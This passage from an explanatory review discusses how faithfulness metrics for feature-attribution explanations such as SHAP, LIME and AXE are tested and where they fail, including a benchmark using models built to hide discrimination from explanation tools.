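For a linear model d is zero, so the theorem does not apply. Han and colleagues therefore propose, as a minimum requirement, that a method should recover the model when the model has the same form as the explanation. Richer explanations can also reduce d. If the explanation consists of one curve per feature, for instance, d is zero for every additive function. 1 − R²_add measures the same kind of mismatch as d, but averaged over the data rather than in the worst case.

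*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. Suppose a model relies more on x₁ than x₂, and retraining produces an equally accurate model that relies more on x₂. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unordered. Tests on a single formula cannot reveal this conflict because they involve only one function.

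### Whether people can use a faithful explanation

Accurate feature contributions may still lead people to the wrong decision. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results. But a feature can also have a Shapley value of zero because its positive and negative effects cancel, as in exclusive-or at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The criterion could therefore have affected survival results even if the software computed the values correctly.

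Only studies with people can show how often such mistakes occur, and most papers proposing new methods don't include any. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu et al., 2025) cites a review of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods. One in seven included a user study, and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. The paper also cites several user studies that found explanations useful mainly when they help people predict what the model will do.

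The husky experiment nearly measured both faithfulness and usefulness. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained the classifier to rely on snow, so they knew what a faithful explanation should highlight, and they recorded whether people stopped trusting the classifier. But they did not compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. A fuller experiment could give some participants correct attributions for a known function and others corrupted ones, then compare how well the two groups predict the function's output. If both groups did equally well, faithfulness would not have helped them.

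Selbæk and Hammer use a fixed calculation, rather than a person, to predict the model's output by adding up the curves from an explanation. This is cheaper than a user study and measures how much information the explanation contains. They acknowledge that an explanation that spreads this information over forty features could score well even though nobody could use it.

### Scoring explanations without knowing the answer

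Metrics that score explanations directly on the real model also need validation. Selbæk and Hammer devised a way to test them without ground truth. They deliberately damaged explanations and recorded how often each metric rated the intact version as better.

They damaged the curves either by adding random noise, measured relative to each curve's standard deviation, or by shuffling each curve's values, so that the effect of a high income might be assigned to a low one. The table gives results for models trained on the 13 real datasets. Chance level is 50%.

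| Metric | What it rewards | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | attributions that match the effect of replacing groups of features | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | curves that add up to the model's predictions | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | explanations that change little when the input changes slightly | 96% | 96% | 96% |
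| Infidelity | attributions that predict the effect of small random changes | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| Sparseness | attributions concentrated on few features (Gini index) | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| Complexity | attributions concentrated on few features (entropy) | 34% | 34% | 28% |

Shuffled explanations usually got better infidelity scores than the correct ones. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because shuffling preserves the sizes of the effects, on which the metric mostly depends. Damaged explanations also scored better than correct ones on sparseness and complexity at every level of noise. Noise tends to exaggerate the effect of some feature, which concentrates the attributions and improves both scores.

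Max-sensitivity's good result is weak evidence that it measures faithfulness. Noise and shuffling make smooth curves jagged, and a jagged curve changes more when the input moves. If someone instead reversed the sign of every attribution, max-sensitivity would stay the same, even though the explanation would be wrong about the direction of every effect. The test can rule out a metric that scores damaged explanations as better, but a metric that passes may detect only the kinds of damage in the test. Selbæk and Hammer also point out that damaging curves may favour curve-based metrics like their own.

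Rebuilding a model's predictions from feature attributions can be a misleading test of those attributions. SHAP values always sum to the output minus the average output, so a tester who predicts new cases by interpolating these sums is just interpolating the model's outputs. Fabricated attributions with the same sums would score equally well. Selbæk and Hammer avoid this by building a separate curve for each feature. In Carmichael and Scheirer's real-data experiments, how well the contributions added up to the output was also an inconsistent guide to how faithful they were, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 1.00.

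Rawal and colleagues object to metrics that alter the input, because these can give higher scores to methods that make the same alterations. If a metric measures how well a linear explanation predicts the outputs for randomly altered inputs, the explanation fitted to those inputs gets the best score by definition. With normally distributed alterations and squared error, that explanation is a form of LIME. Benchmarks with a ground truth have the same circularity.

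Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. For each case, it takes the n features with the largest attributions, finds the cases most similar on those features alone, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for these neighbours. An explanation scores well if this prediction is usually correct.

One test of AXE used models designed to hide discrimination. On real cases, each model based its decision on a protected feature such as race or sex, but it led LIME or SHAP to report a harmless feature as the most important. In all ten comparisons, AXE scored the correct explanation (0.955 to 1.000) higher than the false ones (0.680 to 0.765). A metric that measures how much the output changes when the most important features change failed in three of the ten, and the equivalent metric for the least important features failed in seven.

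However, AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, which a feature can do even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ is positive and ignores x₂, and the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. With enough data and neighbours, an explanation that names only x₂ would score about 80%, or 100% if x₂ were an exact copy of x₁. Conversely, the model in the suppressor example uses x₂, but naming x₂ alone would score 50% because it is independent of the output. The hidden-discrimination test would be harder if the harmless feature were strongly correlated with the protected one.

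Rawal and colleagues also criticize ground-truth scores that ignore differences between explanations. If a linear model has coefficients of 0.7 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂, a score based on ranks and signs is the same for every explanation with a larger positive value for x₁ than for x₂. This criticism applies to AXE, which uses only the set of top features and ignores the sizes and signs of their attributions, but not to benchmarks that compare exact contributions for each case.

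*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) applies AXE to groups of models that predict about equally well. AXE can distinguish these models only where their outputs differ on the available data. For example, if x₂ always equals x₁, a model that outputs 1 when x₁ is positive and a model that outputs 1 when x₂ is positive give the same output in every case. Any explanation then gets the same AXE score for both models, although they use different features.
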